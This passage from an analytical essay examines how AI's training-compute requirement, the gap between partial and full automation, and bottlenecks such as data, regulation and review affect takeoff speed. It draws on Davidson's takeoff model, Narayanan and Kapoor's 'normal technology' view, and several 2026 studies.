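Making the software loop 16 times as fast shortens takeoff by about nine months, while narrowing the gap by two orders of magnitude shortens it by two years. The example leaves out the help from partly automated research, and including it would reduce the effect of the gap. But most of takeoff is still over before the loop reaches full strength, unless AI takes over AI research very early in takeoff.

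### How the requirement affects the loop

The formula for successive doublings after AI takes over research does not include the compute requirement. Davidson and Houlden's model seems to omit it partly because they fix the starting point at 30 AI copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. They chose numbers that match a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers use the same hardware after training to run AI that needs as much computation as a human brain, they get the equivalent of a million researchers, or 1,000 for each of the 1,000 people a leading company might employ.

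The starting point depends on the training run, so the next table applies their formula to three sizes. It divides the additional labour evenly between more copies and faster thinking. The first column shows physical compute, not effective compute.

| Training run (physical FLOP) | Human-equivalent AI researchers | Speed-up of software progress | First doubling (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 2.5 times | 36 |
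| 10²⁸ | 1 million | 16 times | 6 |
| 10³⁰ | 100 million | 100 times | 1 |

With the same *r* and *p*, the loop starts about 40 times as fast in the last row as in the first. A lower requirement therefore makes this part of takeoff slower, if developers train the system as soon as they have enough hardware. The figure in the last row is probably too high, since 100 times is well above the range that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible, and a shortage of compute for experiments would slow down that many researchers.

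More hardware also allows more experiments. In their model, ten times as much compute for experiments doubles the pace of progress if the number of researchers stays the same. But they point out that the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs for the best existing systems. If a higher requirement makes these experiments grow as fast as the hardware, developers can run no more of them than before.

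But a low requirement can speed up the loop if developers already have far more hardware than one training run needs, because they can then run many full-size experiments at once.

The requirement may also change *r*. Forethought argues that the sooner AI takes over AI research, the less likely *r* is to have fallen below 1, because researchers will have used up fewer of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden estimate that *r* would be about 1.7 with today's algorithms and fixed hardware. They assume that algorithms can improve by about ten orders of magnitude, and that *r* falls by 0.17 with each order of magnitude until it reaches zero. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would therefore lower *r* to their median of 1.2.

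Suppose the requirement is 1,000 times higher than expected, and developers close half of the gap, in orders of magnitude, with better algorithms. They would then use up another 1.5 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress before AI takes over the research. *r* would fall to about 0.9, and the loop would slow down instead of speeding up.

This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a higher requirement leaves the total room for improvement unchanged. Davidson and Houlden estimate that room partly by comparing AI with the brain, which uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over 30 years. If the requirement is higher because today's algorithms learn less efficiently than they thought, the best possible algorithms could still be just as good, and the room would grow from ten to 13 orders of magnitude. Developers would have used 4.5 of the 13, and *r* would be about 1.1. Forethought's argument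 is stronger when AI arrives late for another reason, such as slow hardware growth that forces developers to rely more on algorithms.

A wide gap can also use up easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden note that if full automation would make software progress 30 times as fast, earlier systems may already have made it 10 times as fast. Much of the progress would then happen before full automation, leaving less for the feedback loop afterwards.

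In another version of the model, AI's contribution to research rises gradually over five years. The chance of making ten years of progress in one year increases from 17% to 32%. This version starts from less advanced algorithms, so it uses a higher *r* and allows more room for improvement. The increase therefore doesn't show that gradual automation makes the loop stronger.

### Which measures of takeoff are independent

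The ratio between successive doubling times determines whether the loop accelerates and how sharply. Only this ratio is independent of how much compute AGI takes to train, provided *r* and *p* don't change with that requirement. Someone who knew *r* and *p* could then estimate the ratio without knowing the requirement.

The time from AGI to superintelligence depends on the compute requirement, because the requirement affects how long the first doubling takes. Davidson's forecast of less than a year may therefore not hold if developers can run only a few copies of the first AGI. The time from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% depends on the requirement even more, because it includes the time needed to cross the compute gap between them.

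In the AI Futures Model, early arrival also goes with a faster loop. Doublings shorten at least as sharply as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all its simulations, and in 35% of those where AI surpasses the best human coders by 2027. The AI Futures Project explains that some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after AI surpasses those coders. It also built in a correlation between how quickly coding and research taste improve, so part of the link is assumed, as in Davidson's simulations.

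Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, isn't sure that the link is real. He suspects that a late takeoff would be extremely fast, both because of the hardware overhang and because the first methods to succeed would use compute inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement. If he is right, takeoff after AI takes over the research could be slower when AI arrives early, even if *r* is higher.

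## The view that bottlenecks other than compute will slow takeoff

The software feedback loop can run on existing chips, but AI needs more than good algorithms to take over the economy's cognitive work. It may also need practical knowledge that nobody has recorded, new machinery, reorganised workplaces, and regulatory approval. If these take decades, capable AI could arrive early but the transition to automation could still be slow.

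Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, however fast AI methods improve.

### From a new method to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods, such as large language models, from developing products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through society. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

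Adoption is even slower where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime. In most of them, organisations still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool for predicting sepsis from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Laws such as the EU AI Act also require caution in such areas.

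People change their habits slowly even when little can go wrong. A study cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The figures are a poor guide to current use because AI has improved a great deal since then, but they show how much a count of users can overstate the change in people's work.

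*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) includes the costs of checking, liability and integration in an economic model. It assumes that AI can do up to 60% of tasks and that firms eventually adopt it for 80% of those, which limits AI to 48% of all tasks. Neither percentage was measured. If a limit like this were permanent, AI would never reach full automation.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, whereas AI that can do all cognitive work could plan the new layout, write the software to connect the AI to older systems and train the staff. Davidson also expects very advanced AI to shorten deployment delays. But it couldn't make patients in a drug trial respond sooner, so past delays are better evidence about regulated and physical work than about office work.

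Narayanan and Kapoor also expect what counts as full automation to keep changing, because automated work becomes cheap and people turn to other tasks, some of them new. Davidson's measure weights tasks by their value in 2020, so new tasks don't count. AI could therefore reach full automation by his measure while people still earned their living from work that didn't exist in 2020.

### Practice outside the laboratory

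Slow adoption delays AI's impact, but it delays capability only if AI has to learn from being used. Narayanan thinks it does, and writes in his slides that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay by Second Thoughts, treats whether developers can build AGI in isolation as central to the disagreement.

Self-driving cars show how slow this kind of learning can be. AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect data that improved the software again. But for safety, they could expand the driving only gradually, and the process took over two decades.

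Suppose a task takes a million hours of supervised practice to learn, and developers begin with 1,000 hours a year, which safety rules allow them to double annually. They will reach a total of a million hours in the tenth year, and more compute would speed this up only if simulated practice could replace real practice.

Much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, so AI may have to learn complex work separately in each sector or even each firm. Privacy rules can prevent firms from pooling what their systems learn. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies won't let developers run as many of these as they want.

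The Full Takeoff Model leaves out data and training environments. Davidson acknowledges that takeoff could therefore be slower or faster than the model predicts, depending on how quickly developers can obtain them. Investment and automation would speed up data collection as well as computing, but the supply of high-quality data isn't already doubling every one to three years. He suggests that a fuller model might have a combined gap that developers could cross with more compute or with better data and environments.

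Market incentives may direct data collection towards tasks where data is scarce. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which firms automate a task more easily as they accumulate data about it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the remaining human tasks are a severe bottleneck, but in the model firms then have a strong reason to invest in tasks with little data, and automation eventually spreads to every task. If tasks substitute easily, investment flows to those that already have plenty of data, and automation could in principle stay confined to a few.

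### Tasks that hold back the total

Economists call the least productive steps in a process weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, summarises several models of them. In one by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so extra output on some tasks makes up poorly for scarce output on others. As a result, human labour, which improves slowly, holds back growth. Another model in the summary allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The existence of weak links therefore doesn't determine how long they will limit what AI adds.

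Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argue that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation of ordinary work rather than from automating research. They reason in part that doing a researcher's whole job takes such a wide range of abilities that an AI with all of them could do many other jobs too. If so, AI is unlikely to finish automating research long before it can automate the rest of the economy.

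*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures weak links in software development, using public activity and Microsoft's internal records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on an assigned task without supervision. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all of them.

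| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Developers who adopted AI coding tools wrote far more code, but releases rose by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users were slow to find them. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment, although the researchers used tests with non-AI coding tools as a check. The data exclude most software that companies write for internal use, which includes much of the code inside AI laboratories.

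The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. The Full Takeoff Model's parameter ρ is related to this elasticity:

> elasticity of substitution = 1/(1 − ρ)

An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to a ρ of −3. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.67. The next table shows the boost from automation that his formula gives for each value.

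| Share of tasks that AI does | Minimum boost | Maximum boost, ρ = −0.5 | Maximum boost, ρ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 2.5 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 6.3 times |

At the lower elasticity, running vast numbers of AI copies adds little. The minimum boost is the same at both elasticities because it comes from people moving to the tasks that remain. In the earlier calculation, that boost alone made progress across the gap about 2.5 times as fast. With ρ at −3, unlimited copies raise this only to about 3.1 times, compared with 7.8 times at Davidson's value. Strong bottlenecks therefore make a takeoff of months less likely, but they don't by themselves turn a takeoff of a few years into one of several decades.

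Applying the estimate to AI research is speculative, because the estimate describes successive stages of writing software, not all the tasks in a research programme. The calculation also assumes that people switch tasks immediately. If nobody switches, and AI produces unlimited output on half of all tasks, total output rises by only 26% when ρ is −3.

Davidson thinks this second assumption matters most where AI takes over whole jobs, because the workers then have to find and learn new ones. Someone who loses only part of a job to AI can spend more time on the rest. Davidson cites a 2018 finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but could fully automate few occupations.

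### Machinery and robots

Cognitive work also needs equipment and materials to have an effect. For example, planning cannot replace the materials in a house. Davidson's summary estimates that unlimited AGIs with today's machinery could raise world output about sixfold. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives about fourfold, with technology also held constant. Davidson guesses that the limit for research on computer hardware is about 100-fold.

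These limits still allow very fast growth for a while. Even a fourfold rise would allow more than seven years of growth at 20% a year. After that, growth would depend on new technology and on how quickly people and AI could build more machines.

According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, output takes off quickly only if AI goes from replacing little labour to replacing nearly all of it in a short time, and if there is enough capital soon afterwards to replace that labour many times over. Computing power has grown fast enough to make the second condition plausible for cognitive work, but other physical capital usually grows much more slowly.

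A shortage of robots would mainly slow AI's impact, because Davidson's measure of takeoff time counts only cognitive tasks. It would also slow progress in AI's capabilities if AI needed to practise using robots. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* points out that Davidson's model represents such bottlenecks only through the share of tasks that machinery performs, and advises him to explain this earlier.

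### How delays change the link

Takeoff time depends on the difference between the delay at full automation and the delay at the 20% threshold:

> takeoff time with delays = takeoff time without delays + delay at 100% − delay at 20%

The date of full automation depends only on the delay at 100%. In the invented cases below, AI becomes capable of 20% of tasks after 8 years and 100% after 11.

| Bottleneck | Delay at 20% (years) | Delay at 100% (years) | Full automation after (years) | Takeoff time (years) |
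|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Delays every stage equally | 2 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Binds only near full automation | 0 | 5 | 16 | 8 |
| Holds back weak AI more | 2 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

A safety review that takes two years for any system delays the arrival of advanced AI without changing how long takeoff lasts. Scarce practice data for the hardest tasks lengthens takeoff, because it delays full automation after AI can already do the easier tasks. The need to redesign workflows may delay weak AI more than strong AI, since a firm has to divide each job between weak AI and its employees, while strong AI might simply take over the whole job. If the delay is two years for weak AI and six months for strong AI, takeoff measured by impact is 18 months shorter than takeoff measured by capability.

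If the takeoff in capability lasts less than 18 months, then because of these delays, firms could deploy the strong system before they had finished deploying the weak one, and might skip the weak one altogether. Davidson similarly argues that AI might become able to kill everyone if it wanted to before AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to the economy, because deployment delays apply only to the economic impact. The takeoff time measured from the economic milestone to the capability would then be negative.

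He allows for some of this by counting a task only if organisations could adapt to AI within a year. This excludes partial automation that takes longer to arrange, which moves the 20% threshold closer to full automation. The reviewer doubts that narrowing this gap is always a good substitute for modelling the delay. Both can shorten takeoff, but the path of progress may be very different between the two.

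Bottlenecks near full automation affect the link between the compute requirement and takeoff speed differently depending on when work on them starts. Suppose that with a low requirement, AI can do 20% of tasks after four years and developers have enough compute for full automation after six. With a high requirement, these milestones come after 15 and 20 years.

| Bottleneck near full automation | Takeoff time, low requirement (years) | Takeoff time, high requirement (years) |
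|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| Five years of work that starts once compute suffices | 7 | 10 |
| Work that finishes in year 20 regardless of compute | 16 | 5 |

In the second row, a low requirement still goes with a shorter takeoff, but the proportional difference is much smaller. In the third row, takeoff is more than three times as long with a low requirement as with a high one, because partial automation arrives 11 years earlier while the date of full automation stays the same.

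The third row is the strongest case for early AI and a slow transition. It fits bottlenecks that people are already working to remove at a pace that doesn't depend on better AI, such as a shortage of practice data that takes a long programme of robot building to fix. It fits self-driving less well, because developers there needed better AI before they could safely collect more data. The example also leaves out any help from partial automation in removing the bottleneck, although AI would have 16 years to help.

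### Davidson's adjustments

Davidson used his judgment to adjust his forecast for what the simulations leave out. He generally made takeoff about 30% longer to allow for delays. He also added roughly ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because capabilities might jump.

| Percentile | Whole economy: simulations (years) | Whole economy: Davidson's forecast | AI research: simulations | AI research: Davidson's forecast |
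|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

For the whole economy, the two adjustments almost cancel at the median and mainly widen the range. The 90th percentile is about 16 times the 10th in the simulations and about 67 times in his own forecast. The forecast includes ordinary testing and gradual deployment but no unusually large effort to slow AI down.

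Lengthening every takeoff by exactly 30% would not change the correlation between takeoff length and the compute requirement. Delays weaken that correlation only if they vary from case to case for reasons unrelated to compute, as delays from data shortages and regulation probably would. Davidson doesn't estimate how much they vary, so we can't tell from his adjustment how much of the correlation would remain.

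A 30% addition is also tiny next to the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Much of this difference arises because he forecasts when AI could do the work, while they forecast when it will have transformed the economy. He disagrees with them more directly about how much obstacles in the wider economy also slow AI development.

### Fewer obstacles inside AI research

A developer can use its AI for its own research without first persuading hospitals or factories to adopt it. Davidson expects only short delays in AI research and chip production. The reviewer adds that AI research is close to purely cognitive work, that computers can sometimes check whether code is correct, and that benchmarks make some progress easy to measure. AI companies are also among the firms best able to reorganise their work around AI. AI capability could therefore advance quickly before most of the economy has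 changed much.

This reply is stronger for research than for chip production. AI might design a better chip in days, but a manufacturer may still have to build or re-equip a factory to make it. Davidson accepts that AGI could arrive before weaker systems have much effect on hardware.

AI research faces obstacles besides the compute needed for experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the field has often crowded around popular ideas and overlooked others, such as neural networks, which it neglected for decades. They cite an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. If automated researchers behave the same way, producing many more papers may add little to progress. But a company that directs its own AI researchers could assign some of them to unfashionable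 ideas, which is harder to arrange among independent scientists.

The GitHub results also suggest that human review could slow AI research, because software development resembles AI research more closely than most work does. Review held back releases even though the work was digital and developers had adopted the tools. An AI laboratory can avoid having to find users for its code, but it still has to check that its code and experiments are right.

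Even a short delay between improving AI and using the improvement limits how far the software feedback loop can accelerate. The reviewer notes that progress can approach infinite speed only if this delay approaches zero. In the earlier example with software returns of 1.5, the first doubling took 30 days and the fifth took 12. The sixth would take a little over nine. If testing and installing each improved system made every doubling take at least ten days, the loop would stop accelerating at the sixth. Efficiency would still double about 36 times a year for as long as algorithms had room to improve.

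## Whether the gap between partial and full automation shrinks with the requirement

The five views differ first on whether the gap between partial and full automation shrinks when AGI requires less compute. If compute grows at a constant rate, a lower requirement shortens takeoff only if the gap also shrinks.

Davidson expects it to shrink. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he lowers his overall guess of four orders of magnitude to two to three if AGI requires 10³⁰ FLOP, and raises it to five to six if AGI requires 10³⁸ or more. The midpoints of those ranges imply a slope:

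> change in the gap per order of magnitude of requirement = (5.5 − 2.5) ÷ (38 − 30) ≈ 0.4

Each tenfold cut in the requirement then narrows the gap by about 0.4 orders of magnitude and lowers the 20% threshold by the other 0.6. Other points within his ranges narrow the gap by 0.25 to 0.5 per tenfold cut. His scenarios also pair a gap of four orders of magnitude with a requirement of 10³⁶, which implies that each tenfold cut narrows the gap by about 0.25 below that level and by up to 0.75 above it. Most of the narrowing therefore happens at high requirements, where the cap from existing systems rules out very little and the guess about the gap depends on what makes the hardest tasks hard.

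### Where the estimate of four comes from

Davidson illustrates the gap with roboticist Hans Moravec's image of a slowly flooding landscape. The land represents all cognitive tasks, its height shows how hard each one is for AI, and the water level shows what AI can do. The gap is how far the water has to rise to go from covering 20% of the land to covering all of it. Nobody has measured how hard all these tasks are for AI, so he relies on six indirect kinds of evidence.

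One is how much language models improve with scale. GPT-3 had about 300 times the effective compute of GPT-2, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson guesses that once AI can readily do 20% of language tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it do all of them, a gap of five orders of magnitude. He lowers this to four because developers have since learned to get more out of each increase in training compute.

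The range is narrower for Go. The best player in the world is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the program AlphaGo, so going from the amateur's level to the best player's takes four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. Starting from just below professional level halves the range. Because a single skill is narrower than all cognitive work, Davidson treats four orders of magnitude as a soft lower bound for this kind of evidence and settles on five.

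The *Takeoff speeds report* also looks at how much difficulty varies between skills. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a set of benchmarks and found that models would pass 90% on the easiest with four to five orders of magnitude less compute than on the hardest. The report reduces this gap to three orders of magnitude, partly because one benchmark closely resembles the models' training task, then adds two because jobs vary more than language tests.

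How a system learns can affect its training compute as much as what it learns. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, has about as many parameters as OpenAI's early language model GPT-1. Training AlphaStar took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, four orders of magnitude more than the 10¹⁹ FLOP used to train GPT-1. If some jobs require training like AlphaStar's and others only require training on text, the gap between partial and full automation is probably wider than four orders of magnitude.

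Comparisons between brains suggest a smaller gap. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software". If the step from chimpanzee to human is enough to cross the gap, the gap is one to two orders of magnitude. If the starting point were instead a rat that evolution had selected for useful work, the gap would be four to six orders of magnitude. Davidson also estimates that, among people, a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. He extrapolates this to a tenfold increase, which he admits is heroic. That is 24 such steps and would add about 110 points, roughly the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. Since a network ten times as large takes about 100 times the training compute, this implies a gap of two orders of magnitude.

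Horizon length, which reflects how long feedback takes to arrive during training, is a reason to expect a wide gap. Suppose AI can learn the easier tasks from feedback that arrives within ten seconds, but AGI has to learn from feedback that takes a month. Even if the two systems are the same size, each training example for AGI then takes over 100,000 times as much compute, so the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude.

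Obstacles to automating part of a job have the opposite effect. In Davidson's example, each task consists of 90 subtasks drawn from the same pool of 100, and organisations can't use AI for any part of a task until AI can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the subtasks in random order, it reaches that threshold for nearly all the tasks at about the same time, when it can do about 89 of the 100 subtasks. AI's share of the work then jumps from almost nothing to nearly 90%. If the subtasks were spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude of training compute, the gap would be about one order of magnitude instead of eight.

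*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a related obstacle. An AI system that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if its errors are scattered and users can't tell where to expect them. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. The paper's model is theoretical, so it gives a reason why useful partial automation might come late but doesn't estimate how late.

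The table shows the figure Davidson takes from each kind of evidence, the weight he gives that evidence on a scale of one to five, and whether it implies that the gap grows with the requirement.

| Evidence | Estimated gap (orders of magnitude) | Weight | Reason for the gap to grow with the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between skills | About 5, with 8 plausible | 4 | Yes, if the hardest tasks need costlier training |
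| Progress within one skill | About 5 | 3 | No |
| Animal brain size | About 3 | 2 | No |
| Human brain size | 2–3 | 3 | No |
| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2, or more if the requirement is high | Yes |
| Obstacles to partial automation | Narrower, without a figure | 4 | No |

If horizon length counts as five, the weighted average of the five numerical estimates is about 4.2. The obstacles to partial automation lower it slightly, which is consistent with his overall guess of four.

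### Why the gap might grow

Go, brain size and language-model scaling each provide an estimate of the factor by which compute has to grow to turn a weak performer into a strong one. None of this evidence implies that the factor depends on how much compute the strong performer needs. If AGI requires more compute than expected because every task needs a larger network, the compute thresholds for partial and full automation rise by the same factor, so the gap between them, measured as a ratio, doesn't change.

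A longer horizon length, by contrast, widens the gap. If AGI has to learn from feedback that takes a year instead of a month, its compute requirement rises 12-fold, while tasks with quick feedback need no extra compute. The gap therefore grows by the same factor as the requirement, a slope of one. Compute-intensive training methods have the same effect if only the hardest tasks need them.

So the slope depends on why the requirement is high. A forecaster would get roughly Davidson's 0.4 by giving a 60% chance to explanations that affect all tasks equally and a 40% chance to explanations that affect only the hardest ones. Davidson doesn't derive it this way. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, simply list being close to AGI as an argument for a gap of one to two orders of magnitude, and being far from it as an argument for four to eight.

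### The reviewer's objection

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* calls the evidence for the gap one of the most serious problems in Davidson's draft. The reviewer argues that the gap depends on how much harder the hardest useful tasks are for AI than the easiest, so variation within one skill is the wrong thing to measure. AI passed the whole human range in some skills before it entered that range in others.

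The range within a skill can also be misleadingly wide. Only the very best Go players earn a living from the game, and champions differ from amateurs in motivation and experience as well as ability. Davidson partly allows for this by starting the range near professional level, but the result still applies only to Go.

The reviewer also objects to averaging estimates that are only lower bounds. Comparisons between brains leave out how uneven AI's abilities are. As Davidson himself points out, calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. The reviewer therefore accepts brain size only as a lower bound on the gap, possibly a very loose one, and would halve the bound from human brains because there is no evidence that people with larger brains learn from more data. If one lower bound is two orders of magnitude and another is five, the gap is at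 least five, and the average of 3.5 has no useful meaning.

The complaint about the brain estimates affects the weighted average more than the one about progress within one skill. Leaving out progress within one skill lowers the average only from 4.2 to 4.0 orders of magnitude. Leaving out the brain estimates as well, because they are lower bounds that fall below the other figures, raises it to 5. The reviewer thinks the gap could even exceed eight, because the four orders of magnitude between AlphaStar and GPT-1 might add to the four between easy and hard benchmarks if the economy needs tasks at both extremes.

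However, the reviewer measures from the easiest useful task, whereas Davidson starts once AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. A very large difference between the two extremes may therefore overstate Davidson's gap.

Accepting the objection would also strengthen the case that the gap grows with the requirement. It would remove the evidence for a constant ratio and leave horizon length and the differences between skills, which can each widen the gap when AGI is harder to train.

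### Newer evidence on uneven abilities

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) have since tested AI on a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They asked experienced workers to judge the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. A result counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. Average success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a substantial written component.

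Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. In METR's tests, which consist mainly of software and research tasks, success falls about four times as steeply with length. Mertens and colleagues found it unlikely that errors in the reported lengths or METR's inclusion of very short tasks explain the difference. They think the kind of task matters more.

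These differences are small compared with the speed of progress. The success rate of leading models rose by eight to ten percentage points a year, so legal work was roughly two years behind maintenance. If effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's data, that lag corresponds to two orders of magnitude of effective compute. This conversion is crude because a field's average hides the differences between its tasks.

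The study also excludes much of the work that is likely to be hardest for AI. The researchers used GPT-4 to estimate how much of a worker's time a language model would save on each task in the catalogue, and kept only tasks with an estimated saving of at least 10%. Every prompt contained all the information the task required, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words, without opening files or consulting colleagues. The full-automation requirement depends on the last tasks AI learns to do, and many of those are probably missing from the study. The two orders of magnitude are therefore better evidence about differences among self-contained written tasks than about the whole gap.

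The results also bear on the horizon argument. The length of tasks that leading models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is a tenfold increase about every nine months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each tenfold increase in task length takes about 0.75 orders of magnitude more effective compute. In Cotra's method, a tenfold longer horizon takes a full order of magnitude more compute.

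That comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect in the horizon argument than for its size. A task's length differs from the time until a developer gets feedback during training. Mertens and colleagues also warn that when success hardly depends on task length, even a small improvement makes the doubling time look very short.

In their comparison of models, those with more than 100 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks, with only modest gains on long ones. Models from 2025 outperformed those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every length. If longer tasks are harder, greater size helps mostly with easy tasks, while newer methods and data help with both easy and hard ones. In that case, the gap as Davidson defines it, with algorithms fixed at their 2020 level, could be wider than the one developers actually have to close as their methods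 improve.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on where people still outperform AI, describes sharper contrasts. In tests of AI research engineering, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. The agents date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures understate what current systems can do. They still suggest that difficulty varies more in long projects than in the self-contained tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied. The review's finding that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks has little bearing on a gap that covers only cognitive work.

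None of these studies varies or estimates the full-automation requirement. They help show how uneven AI's abilities are, but they can't show whether the unevenness would be smaller if AGI turned out to be easier to train.

### Three assumptions about the gap

The next table compares three ways the gap could depend on the requirement. In all three, effective compute starts at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2022, and grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and the gap is four orders of magnitude if AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP. For other requirements, the first version keeps the gap at four orders of magnitude. The second changes it by 0.4 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude change in the requirement. The third keeps it at 35% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the 2022 run and the requirement.

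| Full-automation requirement (FLOP) | Years from 2022 to AGI | Takeoff time, fixed gap (years) | Takeoff time, slope of 0.4 (years) | Takeoff time, proportional gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 11 | 8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 10³³ | 17 | 8 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 10³⁶ | 23 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10³⁸ | 27 | 8 | 9.6 | 9.4 |

If the gap is fixed, the compute requirement affects when AGI arrives but not how long takeoff lasts. Lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³³ FLOP brings AGI six years sooner, and takeoff still lasts eight years. At the lowest requirement, though, a gap of four orders of magnitude would exceed Davidson's cap.

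With a slope of 0.4, the same change in the requirement also shortens takeoff by 2.4 years, or 0.4 years for each year sooner that AGI arrives. With a proportional gap, it shortens takeoff by 2.1 years, and takeoff is always the last 35% of the time until AGI.

The last two columns are similar because Davidson's guesses for the gap are roughly proportional to the distance from the 2022 run to AGI. The gap is about 45% of that distance if the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP, 35% if it is 10³⁶ and 41% if it is 10³⁸.

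Setting the gap as a proportion of the distance to the requirement makes sense only if the starting point stays fixed. If a forecaster updates the starting point once the largest training run reaches an effective compute of 10²⁸ FLOP, a requirement of 10³⁶ is eight orders of magnitude away instead of 11.5. A gap of 35% of that distance then shrinks from 4 orders of magnitude to 2.8, even though training a larger model doesn't change how much harder some tasks are than others.

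*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, has separate parameters for the requirement and the gap. In its formula, the share of tasks that AI can do rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude of effective compute, from today's level at the start of the gap to 100% at the end. The formula allows any combination of the two parameters, so a user who changes only the requirement implicitly assumes that the gap stays the same.

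Even a slope of 0.4 doesn't guarantee a strong link, because the gap also varies for reasons unrelated to the requirement. At a constant growth rate, the correlation between years to AGI and takeoff time is:

> correlation = (slope × R) ÷ √((slope × R)² + G²)

*R* is the standard deviation of the requirement, and *G* is the standard deviation of the gap among cases with the same requirement, both in orders of magnitude. Suppose *R* is three and *G* is two, which seems reasonable given that Davidson finds gaps from one to eight plausible. A slope of 0.4 then gives a correlation of about 0.5, so differences in the requirement account for about a quarter of the variance in takeoff time. With a slope of 0.25, they account for an eighth. If partly automated research also speeds up progress, the correlation is lower, because a wider gap then brings AGI sooner.

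### What would settle the question

The reviewer suggests mapping intellectual work as a landscape in which area represents market size and height represents how hard each task is for AI relative to a competitive human worker, in orders of magnitude. Researchers would need a representative sample of paid work, including long projects that involve files, tools and colleagues. For each task, they would estimate the effective compute at which AI matches a professional. Estimates for the hardest tasks would remain extrapolations until AI reached that level, but the map would replace comparisons with Go and chimpanzees.

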